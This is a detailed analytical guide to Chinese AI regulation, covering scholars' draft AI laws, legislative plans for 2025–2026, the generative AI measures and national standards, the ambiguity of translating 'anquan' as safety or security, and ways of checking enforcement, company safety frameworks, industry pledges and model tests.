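English labels made Zhang's draft look more official than it was. The cover note to CSET's translation (Zhang and Yang, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*) calls the text a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law", though it adds that the draft had circulated among legal scholars. CSET also translated 学者建议稿 as "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", which could suggest that the government had asked scholars to comment on its own bill. The Chinese means a draft that scholars are suggesting. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the text as *Artificial Intelligence Law of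 the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), and the words "Scholars' Draft" are a better guide to its status than the labels "Proposed" and "Official source", which appear side by side under the title.

These drafts are still useful evidence of what well-placed advisers would accept. Zhou and Zhang later co-wrote an article in *Science* with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Concordia AI, they argued for simplifying and harmonising China's existing rules, perhaps through a single law. The two rivals therefore agreed on quite a lot, but neither could introduce a bill in the legislature.

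#### The plans of 2025

The State Council's 2025 plan no longer named an AI Law and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee's plan asked the relevant departments to research and draft such legislation but set no date for any debate. *China x AI Reference list* noted that this plan did not list an intention to draft an AI Law that year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* judged that Beijing was in no rush but had kept the subject on the agenda.

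Zhang Linghan argued in two newspapers that the government had changed its method but was as committed as before. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* translated much of one article. Zhang pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law and a revision of the Company Law had dropped out of annual plans before the legislature passed them. These precedents show that a missing bill can return, though not that it is likely to. As the lead author of a draft, Zhang also had a reason to be hopeful. But Zhang also predicted that AI provisions would go into other laws, such as the road traffic law. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee reviewed a revision of that law, with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, in August 2026.

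A suggestion from a few of the National People's Congress's nearly 3,000 deputies is some evidence of interest in a law, but it is not a bill. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, wrote in its tracker that "representatives from the National People's Congress" had proposed an AI law on 24 June 2025, which some readers may have taken to mean that the legislature was moving. Geopolitechs had given a more useful account a week earlier. Quan Heng, a Shanghai deputy, and several colleagues had submitted proposals during that year's annual session, and a legal newspaper put them on its front page on 17 June. The congress's own website reposted the newspaper's report.

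#### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee added the article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article passes the first four questions because the legislature issued it, as a law, in final form, with effect from 1 January 2026. It does not pass the fifth, because all its duties fall on the state. It sits in a chapter on support and promotion and requires nothing of developers, so they face no penalty under it. The article has the highest legal rank of any Chinese text on AI, but it requires less of companies than a ministry's rule on chatbots does.

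Before the vote, a headline summary in Singh's *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* called the change "China's proposed AI law", although the article's first sentence correctly described it as an amendment to the cybersecurity law. Concordia and Legal 500 both described the amendment's limited effect accurately.

Even advocates of a comprehensive law did not claim that one was close. In an essay that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarised in late 2025, Zhou Hui called for urgent legislation and argued that the State Council should later gain the power to suspend dangerous AI development. But Zhou conceded that Chinese legal scholars did not agree on the need for a comprehensive law.

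#### Stronger signals in 2026

The State Council's language on AI legislation became firmer and more ambitious in 2026, while the legislature's wording barely changed from 2025. At the legislature's annual session, Justice Minister He Rong said that the government would speed up its study of AI legislation. On 11 May the State Council's plan promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) quotes that plan beside the one from the legislature's Standing Committee, which still listed AI among preparatory items, to be debated if circumstances allowed.

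Much of this is missing from the English version of the interview, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). It opens with a note that China intends to accelerate legislation to improve AI governance. The note omits "comprehensive", the one word that distinguishes a general AI law from another set of narrow rules. Zhi Zhenfeng, one of the two scholars interviewed, expected the narrow rules to come first and a unified law to follow when conditions were ready.

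NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said on 31 July that the commission would speed up the legislative process for an AI law. Two Chinese technology sites punctuated this differently. ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) put the law's name in title marks (《 》), as though a bill with that name existed. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) left them out. Title marks are not audible in speech, so ITHome's were an editor's choice and are not evidence of how far drafting has got.

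Xinhua's list of bills at the August session included no AI law, but the Supreme People's Court gave courts new guidance on 7 September, when it published its opinion on AI disputes. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained in CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the opinion covers digital copies of real people, accidents with driver-assistance systems and some protection for open-source developers. A company that watches only for an AI law could miss rules that courts will apply in its lawsuits.

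In October four institutes, at least three of them part of Zhejiang University, released another expert draft. In Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars said the draft would protect users and reduce duplicate compliance work, which companies had complained about. It followed the Nanjing draft of April, a short statement of principles that later rules could refer to. The label "1.0" on both drafts means only that the scholars plan to revise them.

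The clearest official signal came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise and noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

Three official bodies have said within a year that the work should go faster, so a comprehensive law looks more likely than it did in 2025. The next real evidence would be an official draft from the State Council or on the Standing Committee's agenda. Most bills then need two or three readings, often months apart, so a general AI law is unlikely to take effect before late 2027.

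### The generative AI measures: draft and final text

The generative AI measures became binding on 15 August 2023, but the final text differs from the draft that many foreign readers saw first. The CAC had published that draft on 11 April. Comparing the two texts shows the main changes.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public in China | The same kind of public services, but with an explicit exemption for companies, universities and others that do not offer them |
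| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before any service to the public | Only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
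| Users' real identities | Providers must collect them | No such clause, though other laws may require it |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline |
| Penalty where no other law applies | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases; suspension or closure of the service | Warnings and orders to correct; suspension in serious cases; no fine |

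Baidu opened its chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Someone who had read only the draft might have concluded that no Chinese company could lawfully launch a chatbot, because they would have believed that one false answer broke the rules.

The same reader would have been right about political control, because the ban on content that threatens state power or national unity stayed, as did the requirement that output reflect "core socialist values". The drafters mostly removed promises that engineers could not keep. They also narrowed the rules' scope, and a university laboratory that read only a headline about "softer" rules would not learn that it was now exempt.

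The final text sets no fine of its own, but it directs regulators first to the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data and personal information. A provider can therefore still pay a large fine under one of those laws for something it did with generative AI.

### When a voluntary standard works as a requirement

The six questions can also make a document seem less binding than it is. In April 2025 the Standardization Administration published three national standards on generative AI, which took effect that November. The most important, GB/T 45654—2025, covers basic security requirements. The T stands for 推荐 (tuijian, "recommended"), so companies are not legally required to follow it.

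In practice, companies can't ignore the standard if they want to offer a chatbot to the public. The 2023 measures require many providers to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms, but they don't explain in detail what a good assessment contains. The standard does, listing 31 risks in five categories and setting numerical targets for the tests. According to *AI Safety in China #21*, providers have to submit their keyword lists and test questions when they register, so Concordia calls the standards de facto requirements. A company that used its own method would break no standard, but it would have to persuade the regulator that its method was as good, and it could not launch in the meantime.

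Ng's finding that companies largely followed the standard's forerunner supports the same conclusion, but Ng works for Concordia, so it is not independent confirmation. Stronger evidence would be a filing guide from the CAC or one of its local offices that names the standard, or a company's account of a rejected application. The duty to do some kind of assessment is certain. Shanghai's internet regulator announced in June 2025 that it had acted against services that skipped theirs, as Geopolitechs reported.

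Readers can spot other cases by checking whether a company needs something from an official, such as a registration, a licence or a public contract, and whether the official uses the standard to decide. "Voluntary" is a poor description if both are true, but may be quite accurate otherwise. The total in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) doesn't show how many standards impose legal duties, because it counts recommended and mandatory standards alike.

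The drafts of these standards matter for the same reason as drafts of rules. A separate standard on data labelling covers the examples that people mark up to train a model. Its draft required 30% of them to concern security, and the final version requires 3%. An early technical document behind the basic requirements mentioned frontier AI risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. The drafters removed that passage before the first public draft of the national standard and never restored it. A provider can therefore meet the standard's requirements without testing for any of those risks.

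## Checking the translation

A reader who has found the Chinese text and worked out its legal force may still depend on how a translator renders one word. In Chinese AI policy that word is most often anquan (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security". English readers tend to associate "AI safety" with accidents and models that escape human control, and "AI security" with hackers, spies or the protection of the state.

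### One word for safety and security

The words next to anquan often settle its meaning. Some combinations have a fixed English equivalent, and others at least narrow the choice.

| Nearby words | Likely sense of anquan |
|---|---|
| 食品 (food), 生产 (production, in the phrase for workplace safety) | Safety from accidents and physical harm |
| 国家 (national), 意识形态 (ideological) | Security of the state and of Party rule |
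| 网络 (network), 数据 (data) | Security against attacks and leaks |
| 内容 (content) | Control of illegal or politically unwelcome output |
| 失控 (loss of control), 价值对齐 (value alignment) | Safety of advanced models |
| 可控 (controllable) | Either, depending on who is to control what |

The last row causes a lot of trouble. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) noted that Chinese leaders had for years called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The context suggested they wanted national control over the technology. But in summer 2024 the People's Daily used similar words about general-purpose large models, next to a call for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan read that article as being about dangers from the models themselves.

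Sheehan writes "safety/security" only where the context leaves the meaning open. Ding uses the double term more widely, as in the title of ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, a translation of a 2025 CAICT document. That report lists failures of value alignment among its unknown risks, so at least part of it concerns safety in the sense international researchers use. ChinAI also put "safety/security" in the names of all five categories in the 2026 CAICT tests. One category, on automated tools that use AI agents, is probably about cyber defence, so "security" alone might have been clearer. The slash is open about the translator's doubt, but readers still have to work out which meaning applies.

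English names for the same document also vary. Most intermediaries call TC260's framework the AI Safety Governance Framework, but CADE's summary called it a "security" framework, so it helps to try both words when searching in English.

### The Third Plenum sentence

The best-known dispute over anquan concerns the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度 in the Decision that the Party's Central Committee adopted at its Third Plenum on 18 July 2024. The Party published the text three days later, and NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) links to a side-by-side Chinese and English version.

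Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translated the resolution into English on the day of publication. The official English version is dated 22 July. Sheehan quoted the official wording in August and added a more direct translation.

| Chinese | Basic meaning | Official English | Sheehan | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 建立 (jianli) | Set up | institute | establish | set up |
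| 人工智能 (rengong zhineng) | Artificial intelligence | artificial intelligence | AI | AI |
| 安全 (anquan) | Safety or security | to ensure the safety of | safety | security |
| 监管 (jianguan) | Supervise and regulate | oversight | supervision and regulation | supervision |
| 制度 (zhidu) | System or systems | systems | system | system |

#### What commentators concluded

Readers of the official version saw a breakthrough for AI safety. Bit Wise's ChinaTalk article *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* quotes Sheehan's first reaction, that this was "the clearest indication we've seen" that such concerns had reached the top leadership. Concordia AI's review of 2024 points out that the official translators wrote "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents used "security". This is a real change in what Beijing tells foreigners, but the Chinese word was anquan, as usual, so the new English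 word does not show a change in policy.

Bloomberg's word "security" and the order of its list both suggest a different reading. Bloomberg put the clause straight after lines on internet management and generative AI, without comment, so a reader could easily have thought that all three lines were about controlling online content. In the Decision, those two subjects are in item 40, on cyberspace, while the anquan clause is in item 51, in the chapter on national security.

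Item 51 deals with public emergencies, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biological risks and cybersecurity. The Chinese text uses anquan for most of these, while the English alternates between "safety" and "security". The official translators rendered 生物安全 as "biosafety and biosecurity". Sheehan concluded from the other topics in the item that the clause was about large-scale threats to the public. He also said "with confidence" that it did not refer to content that generative AI produces, because item 40 covers that.

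The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is a little too strong. Regulators can also treat political content as an anquan risk under item 51, even though generative AI has a separate line. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, discussed the Decision with Xinhua and, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, promised to maintain "safety/security bottom lines", partly by developing standards. The list of anquan risks in the 2025 standard on generative AI begins with violations of "core socialist values". Colville, then at the China Media Project, used that list to argue that the Chinese idea of AI safety puts the regime's political security first.

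Official explanations of the Decision don't settle the question. Sheehan found that one explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. Ng pointed to the official study materials, which Xi co-edited. In Concordia AI's summary, their message is that safety must not be sacrificed for development. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) looked for an answer in TC260's first governance framework, published that September, and found that it listed both risks to ideological security and the risk of AI seizing control from humans.

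#### What the wording supports

The verb 建立 ("establish") implies that the leadership wanted something new. For generative AI, item 40 of the Decision uses 完善 ("improve"), which implies that a system already existed. Elsewhere the Decision softens 建立 with 探索 ("explore"), as in a plan to explore establishing an immigration system for skilled workers, but it does not do so here.

The word 监管 matters almost as much as anquan. It combines watching with the power to regulate, whereas the similar word 监督 (jiandu) means supervision, such as a legislature's checks on officials. The official English translation uses "oversight" for both. But where the Decision applies 监管制度 to online platforms, the official translation has "regulation", and Geopolitechs' *Tech Policy in the Decision of China's 3rd Plenary* has "supervision". "Oversight" therefore makes the AI clause sound somewhat milder than it needs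 to, though the choice may be only stylistic.

Chinese nouns do not normally show number, so the plural "systems" is not evidence that the original means more than one. The clause also names no agency, law or particular risk. The only deadline is the general one for the Decision's 300 reforms, which Bit Wise gives as 2029. AI Safety in China later called the wording vague compared with an April 2025 Politburo statement that mentioned monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

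A careful paraphrase is that the Party leadership wanted a new system for regulating AI safety or security, and listed AI with other large-scale threats to the public. This wording isn't enough to conclude that China will regulate the risk of losing control of AI or that it will tighten censorship of chatbots, though the new system could do both. Much of the wider disagreement among analysts of Chinese AI policy starts with which of these two readings they find more natural.

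### What an official translation is evidence of

The Chinese government translates many of its own statements, and readers tend to assume these versions are the safest. Mokry (2022), in *What is Lost in Translation?*, tested this assumption on foreign policy by comparing the Chinese and official English versions of 91 speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019. The comparison covered passages on China's world view, goals and means.

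Mokry sorted the differences into three types. Minor differences, such as "world" for "international situation", do not change the meaning. Differences in degree make the same point more or less strongly. Substantive differences change the meaning. In one example, the Chinese describes the United Nations as the core of the "current" global governance system, but the English omits "current" and so loses the hint that the system could change.

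More than half of the documents contained at least one difference, and almost half contained one that was substantive or a matter of degree. In her own summary of the study, *What's Lost in Translation?*, Mokry reports that 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences in degree changed the intentions China signalled. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese version showed more ambition to depart from existing international rules. For example, the Chinese version of the report to the 2017 Party congress referred to accelerating the transformation of global governance, while the English version referred to encouraging its evolution.

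The official English is sometimes stronger than the Chinese. The same congress report said in Chinese that China would "push forward the establishment of" a community with a shared future, but the English version said "build". The type of document also matters. Every Party congress report in the sample contained differences, including an average of three differences in degree, while Xi's domestic speeches contained no differences in degree. The Third Plenum Decision is a similar kind of document to a congress report, so its English is worth checking.

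These percentages do not give an error rate for translations of AI rules. Mokry studied selected passages on foreign policy, and another researcher might draw the line between degree and substance differently. Many domestic AI rules have no official English version.

The differences are probably deliberate. Mokry cites a foreign ministry translator who wrote that his colleagues weigh every word repeatedly. Bell (2022), in *Translators and traitors*, explains that the ministry's Chinese statements are aimed more at a domestic audience, and that the English is often an edited paraphrase. Officials also avoid words that sound bad abroad. Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China's translated foreign affairs discourse* gives the example of 宣传 (xuanchuan), which the government stopped translating as "propaganda" because of the word's negative associations in English.

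An official translation is therefore evidence of what the issuer wants foreigners to read. It is a primary source on Beijing's message to the outside world, but only a secondary one on its instructions to Chinese officials and companies. Bell adds that the English version can be the better guide to China's diplomatic position, because it is written with less concern for how leaders look at home.

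In December 2024, for example, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge whose Chinese title uses only the word anquan, while the English text promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of Carnegie saw the pledge as a sign of agreement with Western developers. Colville replied that ten of the signatories had also helped write the standards that put political content first. The English wording shows how the companies wanted to present themselves abroad, and it is consistent with both views.

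American officials have sometimes distrusted Beijing's English translations too much. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "never right", according to MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate*, but slightly more than half of Mokry's documents contained no difference that mattered. Rubio did have a point about reading the Chinese. Soon after that remark, Foreign Minister Wang Yi used an idiom with him, 好自为之, that is close to "behave yourself", and the official English was "act accordingly".

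### How well machines translate official Chinese

Mokry's study also tested whether free machine translation tools could expose changes in the official English. Mokry ran the Chinese text through Google Translate and DeepL and checked the results against the differences already found by hand. Both tools revealed every difference in degree. Google Translate revealed 94.7% of the substantive differences, and DeepL revealed 97.4%.

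Those percentages fit a total of 38 substantive differences, of which Google Translate missed two and DeepL one. Both tools missed one where China is a 大国 ("great power") in the Chinese text but "a country" in the official English. The results are encouraging, but Mokry knew where to look. Someone who starts with two long texts and no list of differences will probably miss more.

More recent studies cover newer systems but are less informative about contested words. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025) compared ordinary language models with models that reason before they answer, across 15 subject areas and four translation directions. The reasoning models did consistently better in difficult fields, especially on long texts. *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (Zhang, Beard and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Google Translate,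 GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek preserved the meaning and sentiment of various Chinese texts. Such measures may not heavily penalise a translation that uses "security" where "safety" is meant, because the two words are close in meaning.

Another common score, BLEU, has a worse problem. It counts how many words and short runs of words a machine translation shares with a human reference translation. *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation*, by He and Ghassemiazghandi, applies it to the 2023 Government Work Report, the premier's annual policy speech. If the reference is the government's own English version, a high score means that the machine translation resembles the version the reader wants to check.

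The plenum clause shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the reference is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", and a machine produces the same words with "security" instead of "safety". Nine of its ten words match, as do seven of its nine pairs, five of its eight triples and three of its seven runs of four. BLEU multiplies these shares and takes the fourth root:

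(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66

That is a high score for a version that changes the most disputed word. Sheehan's translation is closer to the Chinese but scores zero, because it shares only one word and no word pairs with the reference. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole document, which makes such extremes less likely, but BLEU still gives no extra weight to the most important words.

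Some errors involve the exact terms in the plenum clause. *PolicyLLM* (2026) tested language models with questions about American and Chinese policy and found that they sometimes confused jiandu with jianguan and misread the purpose or ideological framing of policies. The questions tested comprehension rather than translation, but a model that confuses the two words when answering questions may well confuse them when translating.

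Most of the systems named in these studies are no longer the best available, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. But even better models will not remove the ambiguity of anquan, because the sentence alone often doesn't show which meaning is intended. A fluent translation that picks "safety" without comment can make this ambiguity harder to notice than a clumsy one would.

### A check for readers without Chinese

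The following check takes about half an hour for one sentence, once the reader has the Chinese text.

1. **Find the sentence.** Numbers, dates and names in Latin letters look the same in both languages. In the Decision, the item number (51) appears in both. Searching for 人工智能 also works, because Bit Wise found only four mentions of AI in the whole document.
2. **Run two machine translations.** Paste in the whole paragraph, since the neighbouring clauses help. Use tools from different companies, and ask a language model to translate literally and flag any word with more than one plausible meaning. A model may have seen the official English in training and simply repeat it, so agreement with that version is weak confirmation. It is sensible for at least one tool to come from outside China, because Chinese chatbots have to follow content rules.
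3. **Compare them with a human translation.** Mark every word where the versions differ, and check that the human version includes the passage. Geopolitechs, for example, translated many of the Decision's technology sections but left out item 51.
4. **Look up the three or four words that carry the claim.** In the plenum clause these are 建立, 安全, 监管 and 制度. It helps to see how the same translator handled each word elsewhere in the document.
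5. **Check the verbs of obligation**, using the table below.
6. **Ask a reader of Chinese one narrow question.**

| Chinese | Usual English | Force | Common trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 应当, 应 (yingdang, ying) | shall | A duty | A dictionary may give "should", which sounds optional |
| 必须 (bixu) | must | A duty in a rule | In a speech it has only political force |
| 不得 (bude) | must not | A ban | "May not" can sound like a possibility |
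| 可以, 可 (keyi, ke) | may | A permission or a power | It does not mean that anyone will act |
| 宜 (yi) | should | A recommendation in a standard | Looks the same in English as a weak translation of 应 |
| 鼓励, 支持 (guli, zhichi) | encourage, support | No duty on companies | There may still be money behind it |
| 原则上 (yuanze shang) | in principle | A norm with room for exceptions | Summaries leave it out |

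The difference between 应 and 宜 is especially important in technical standards, where 应 marks a requirement and 宜 a recommendation. If a machine translates both as "should", the reader cannot tell which tests a company must pass to meet the standard. Qualifiers such as "as far as possible", "in principle" and "when necessary" also matter. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) describes a program that looks for drafting errors in Chinese standards and picks out sentences containing these phrases, or "shall", "should" or "may", for a closer check.

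Even official translators change these verbs. One sentence in the Decision begins with 允许 (yunxu, "allow") and would let researchers have more control over how profits from their discoveries are shared. In the official English, researchers "will have a greater say", which is a promise rather than a permission.

The question for the Chinese reader should be about the words that the earlier steps left in doubt, such as "In item 51, does anything in the wording limit 安全 to accidents and physical harm, or could it include political content?" A broader question, such as "What does this document say about AI safety?", is likely to get a summary, and the answer will depend on what the reader already thinks of Chinese policy. The reader should see the full paragraph, but not the conclusion that the questioner hopes to reach. It is fine for the reader to answer that the meaning is unclear from the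 wording.

If an important decision depends on a translation, it is worth asking two competent readers to check it. CSIS's *Translation Matters* examines a 2020 State Department paper on China whose conclusions depended heavily on one translation of terms from a 2013 text, and recommends that experts routinely consult each other on such phrases. If the two readers disagree about a word, a briefing should give the Chinese term and both translations.

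## Checking claims about enforcement and company practice

Readers can't tell from the text of a Chinese rule whether companies obey it or officials enforce it. Evidence of that comes from the CAC's lists of registered AI services, published penalties, court cases, companies' own safety documents and tests of the models. Tests are the easiest to check from abroad, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. The official records need more care, mainly because they include successes but not refusals.

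### Filing lists

The CAC publishes lists of generative AI services that have registered under the 2023 measures. An entry gives the model's name, the company, the location and the date. Searching for 生成式人工智能服务已备案信息 ("information on registered generative AI services") should find the notices. Services must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a reader can check an app against the list.

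An entry is good evidence that a company completed the procedure for that model by that date. Since applicants submit keyword lists and test questions, it also suggests that someone looked at how the model handles forbidden content. It is not evidence that anyone tested for help with biological weapons or loss of control, which the national standard leaves out. The company may have since replaced the model with a newer version.

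The CAC counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, many of them specialised tools for one industry. Another 105 applications that called a registered model had gone through a lighter procedure with local offices. A rising total mostly means that more companies want to offer AI services. Readers can't judge how strict the regulator is from the total, because the CAC doesn't publish its rejections. A company missing from the list may have been rejected, but it may also be waiting for a decision, have no public service in China, or use another company's model.

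### Penalties

The CAC and its local offices announce penalties on their websites and social media accounts, usually after a campaign. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and in June it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The figure is evidence of real activity, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an offender is to be caught, because the CAC did not say how many products it had inspected. "Dealt with" can also mean anything from a warning to removal.

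A notice that gives the company's name, the article it violated and the sanction is more useful than a large total. The action by Shanghai's regulator against services that had skipped their security assessments is a helpful example because it connects enforcement to a particular duty, whereas the national figure combines many kinds of offence.

A lack of penalties is weak evidence that companies comply, because regulators often call companies in for a talk (约谈, yuetan) and publicise only some of these meetings. For frontier AI risks, a simpler explanation is that regulators cannot fine a company for skipping a test that no rule requires. ChinAI summarised an interview in which Zhang Linghan, who led one of the scholars' draft laws, said that Chinese regulation does not require regular red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Zhang said that regulation depends mainly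 on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

### Court cases

A judgment can show how a court applies a rule when money is at stake. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan because its service had generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television hero. The court criticised the company for having no complaints channel, no warnings to users and no clear labels. It drew on the 2023 measures to decide how careful the company should have been, so the case is evidence that the measures matter in private lawsuits.

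One Chinese court's judgment is weak evidence of what other courts will do, because Chinese courts do not treat one another's judgments as binding precedents in the way English or American courts do. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court does carry a lot of weight. Yablonskaya reports that, under the official commentary on that court's 2026 opinion, developers and providers are expected to take more care as their software becomes more autonomous, and that the standard is stricter for robots and other physical AI. Later judgments about AI agents will show whether judges apply these standards.

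Outsiders can look for cases in the courts' judgment database, in PKULaw and in Chinese legal newspapers. The courts have put far fewer judgments online since 2021, and the "typical cases" they publicise are chosen to teach a lesson. Finding no case on a subject is therefore weak evidence of how often people sue.

### What companies publish

Many large AI developers have published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with such policies in 2025, none from mainland China.

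The most detailed outside review of Chinese companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek received an F, the same grade as the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. The reviewers attributed the credit they did give them largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own efforts.

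These grades partly measure how much a company tells foreigners. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai answered it. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would score badly. The institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, which probably influenced its choice of indicators. Its panel included one prominent Chinese researcher, Yi Zeng, but the institute keeps each panelist's grades confidential.

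The category grades are more informative than the overall grades, which hide how much a company's results vary between categories. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside review. But Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- for current harms, which includes results on public safety benchmarks, while Meta got a D-.

Survey answers can add information that no public document contains. For the previous edition, from late 2025, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on safety and a written policy of notifying a regulator, and nobody else, if a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. Z.ai has published no framework, so outsiders cannot see where the threshold lies or tell whether a model has crossed it.

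A published framework does not prove good practice either. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, says that companies apply their frameworks unevenly and that outsiders find the commitments hard to verify. The July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives quotations and reasons for each of its 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them. But this method cannot score a company that has published no framework, and readers can easily mistake a missing score for a neutral one.

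### Voluntary commitments

Chinese companies have signed two main sets of frontier safety promises, with different requirements. The first is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. Among Chinese developers, Zhipu signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

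AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written in the months after the July 2025 World AI Conference, found that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. The 2026 index suggests that Z.ai still hadn't done so almost a year later, about 16 months after the deadline. Outsiders can check this with some confidence, as they can few other claims about compliance, because the signatories promised to publish something. DeepSeek and Alibaba lack frameworks, which may be bad practice but doesn't break a promise made in Seoul.

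The second set is the pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT helps run. They promised to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models and advance frontier safety research. CnAISDA presented a revised version at the Shanghai conference in July 2025.

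Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compared the two versions. The first five promises did not change. The sixth, previously about research, expanded to cover preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations, but it no longer mentioned agents or robots and did not define the frontier risks. A new seventh promise covered international exchanges. None of the seven, as Concordia lists them, commits companies to publishing a safety framework.

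Accounts conflict on whether DeepSeek signed the revised version. AI Frontiers says that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Concordia says that the alliance's new website showed five companies joining the original 17, which would make 22 signatories, including DeepSeek. Both could be right if the website carried over the old signatures while AI Frontiers counted only companies that took part again. Until someone compares the two lists of names, it is safe to say only that DeepSeek signed in 2024 and that accounts of 2025 differ.

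The number of signatories is also a poor measure of coverage. The five newcomers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. They raised the total by almost a third, but none of them is a leading developer of frontier models.

There is little evidence on whether companies kept these promises. CAICT began collecting examples in March 2025, and the website summarised 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found the disclosures too generic to show what any one company did. Concordia AI later reported that 13 companies had signed another pledge, on the safety of AI agents, in February 2026. For each pledge, a reader can look for a named company's test result, team or policy from after the signing date. If there isn't one, it is accurate to say that the company signed the pledge, but not that it adopted it.

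### Testing the models

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and repeat a test without help from the company or the government. This is probably outsiders' biggest advantage in checking Chinese AI safety, and they do not have it with most leading American models.

A test can show what one version of a model did under certain conditions, but not why. A model that refuses to help with malware may come from a company with a careful safety team, or from one that copied somebody else's training data. Testing the weights also reveals little about the filters that a company adds to its own website.

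#### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it covers models from 15 leading developers worldwide and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score for how much it could do and a safety score for how well it refuses or behaves. A risk index combines the two scores.

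The summary does not give the formula, so readers need the full report to recalculate an index. Suppose, for illustration, that risk equals capability multiplied by the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. A model with a capability of 50 that refuses 80% of them scores 50 × 0.2 = 10. If its successor has a capability of 70 and refuses just as often, it scores 14, a 40% rise due entirely to capability. If the successor refuses only 60%, it scores 28, nearly three times the original. Readers therefore can't tell from a higher index alone whether safeguards got worse.

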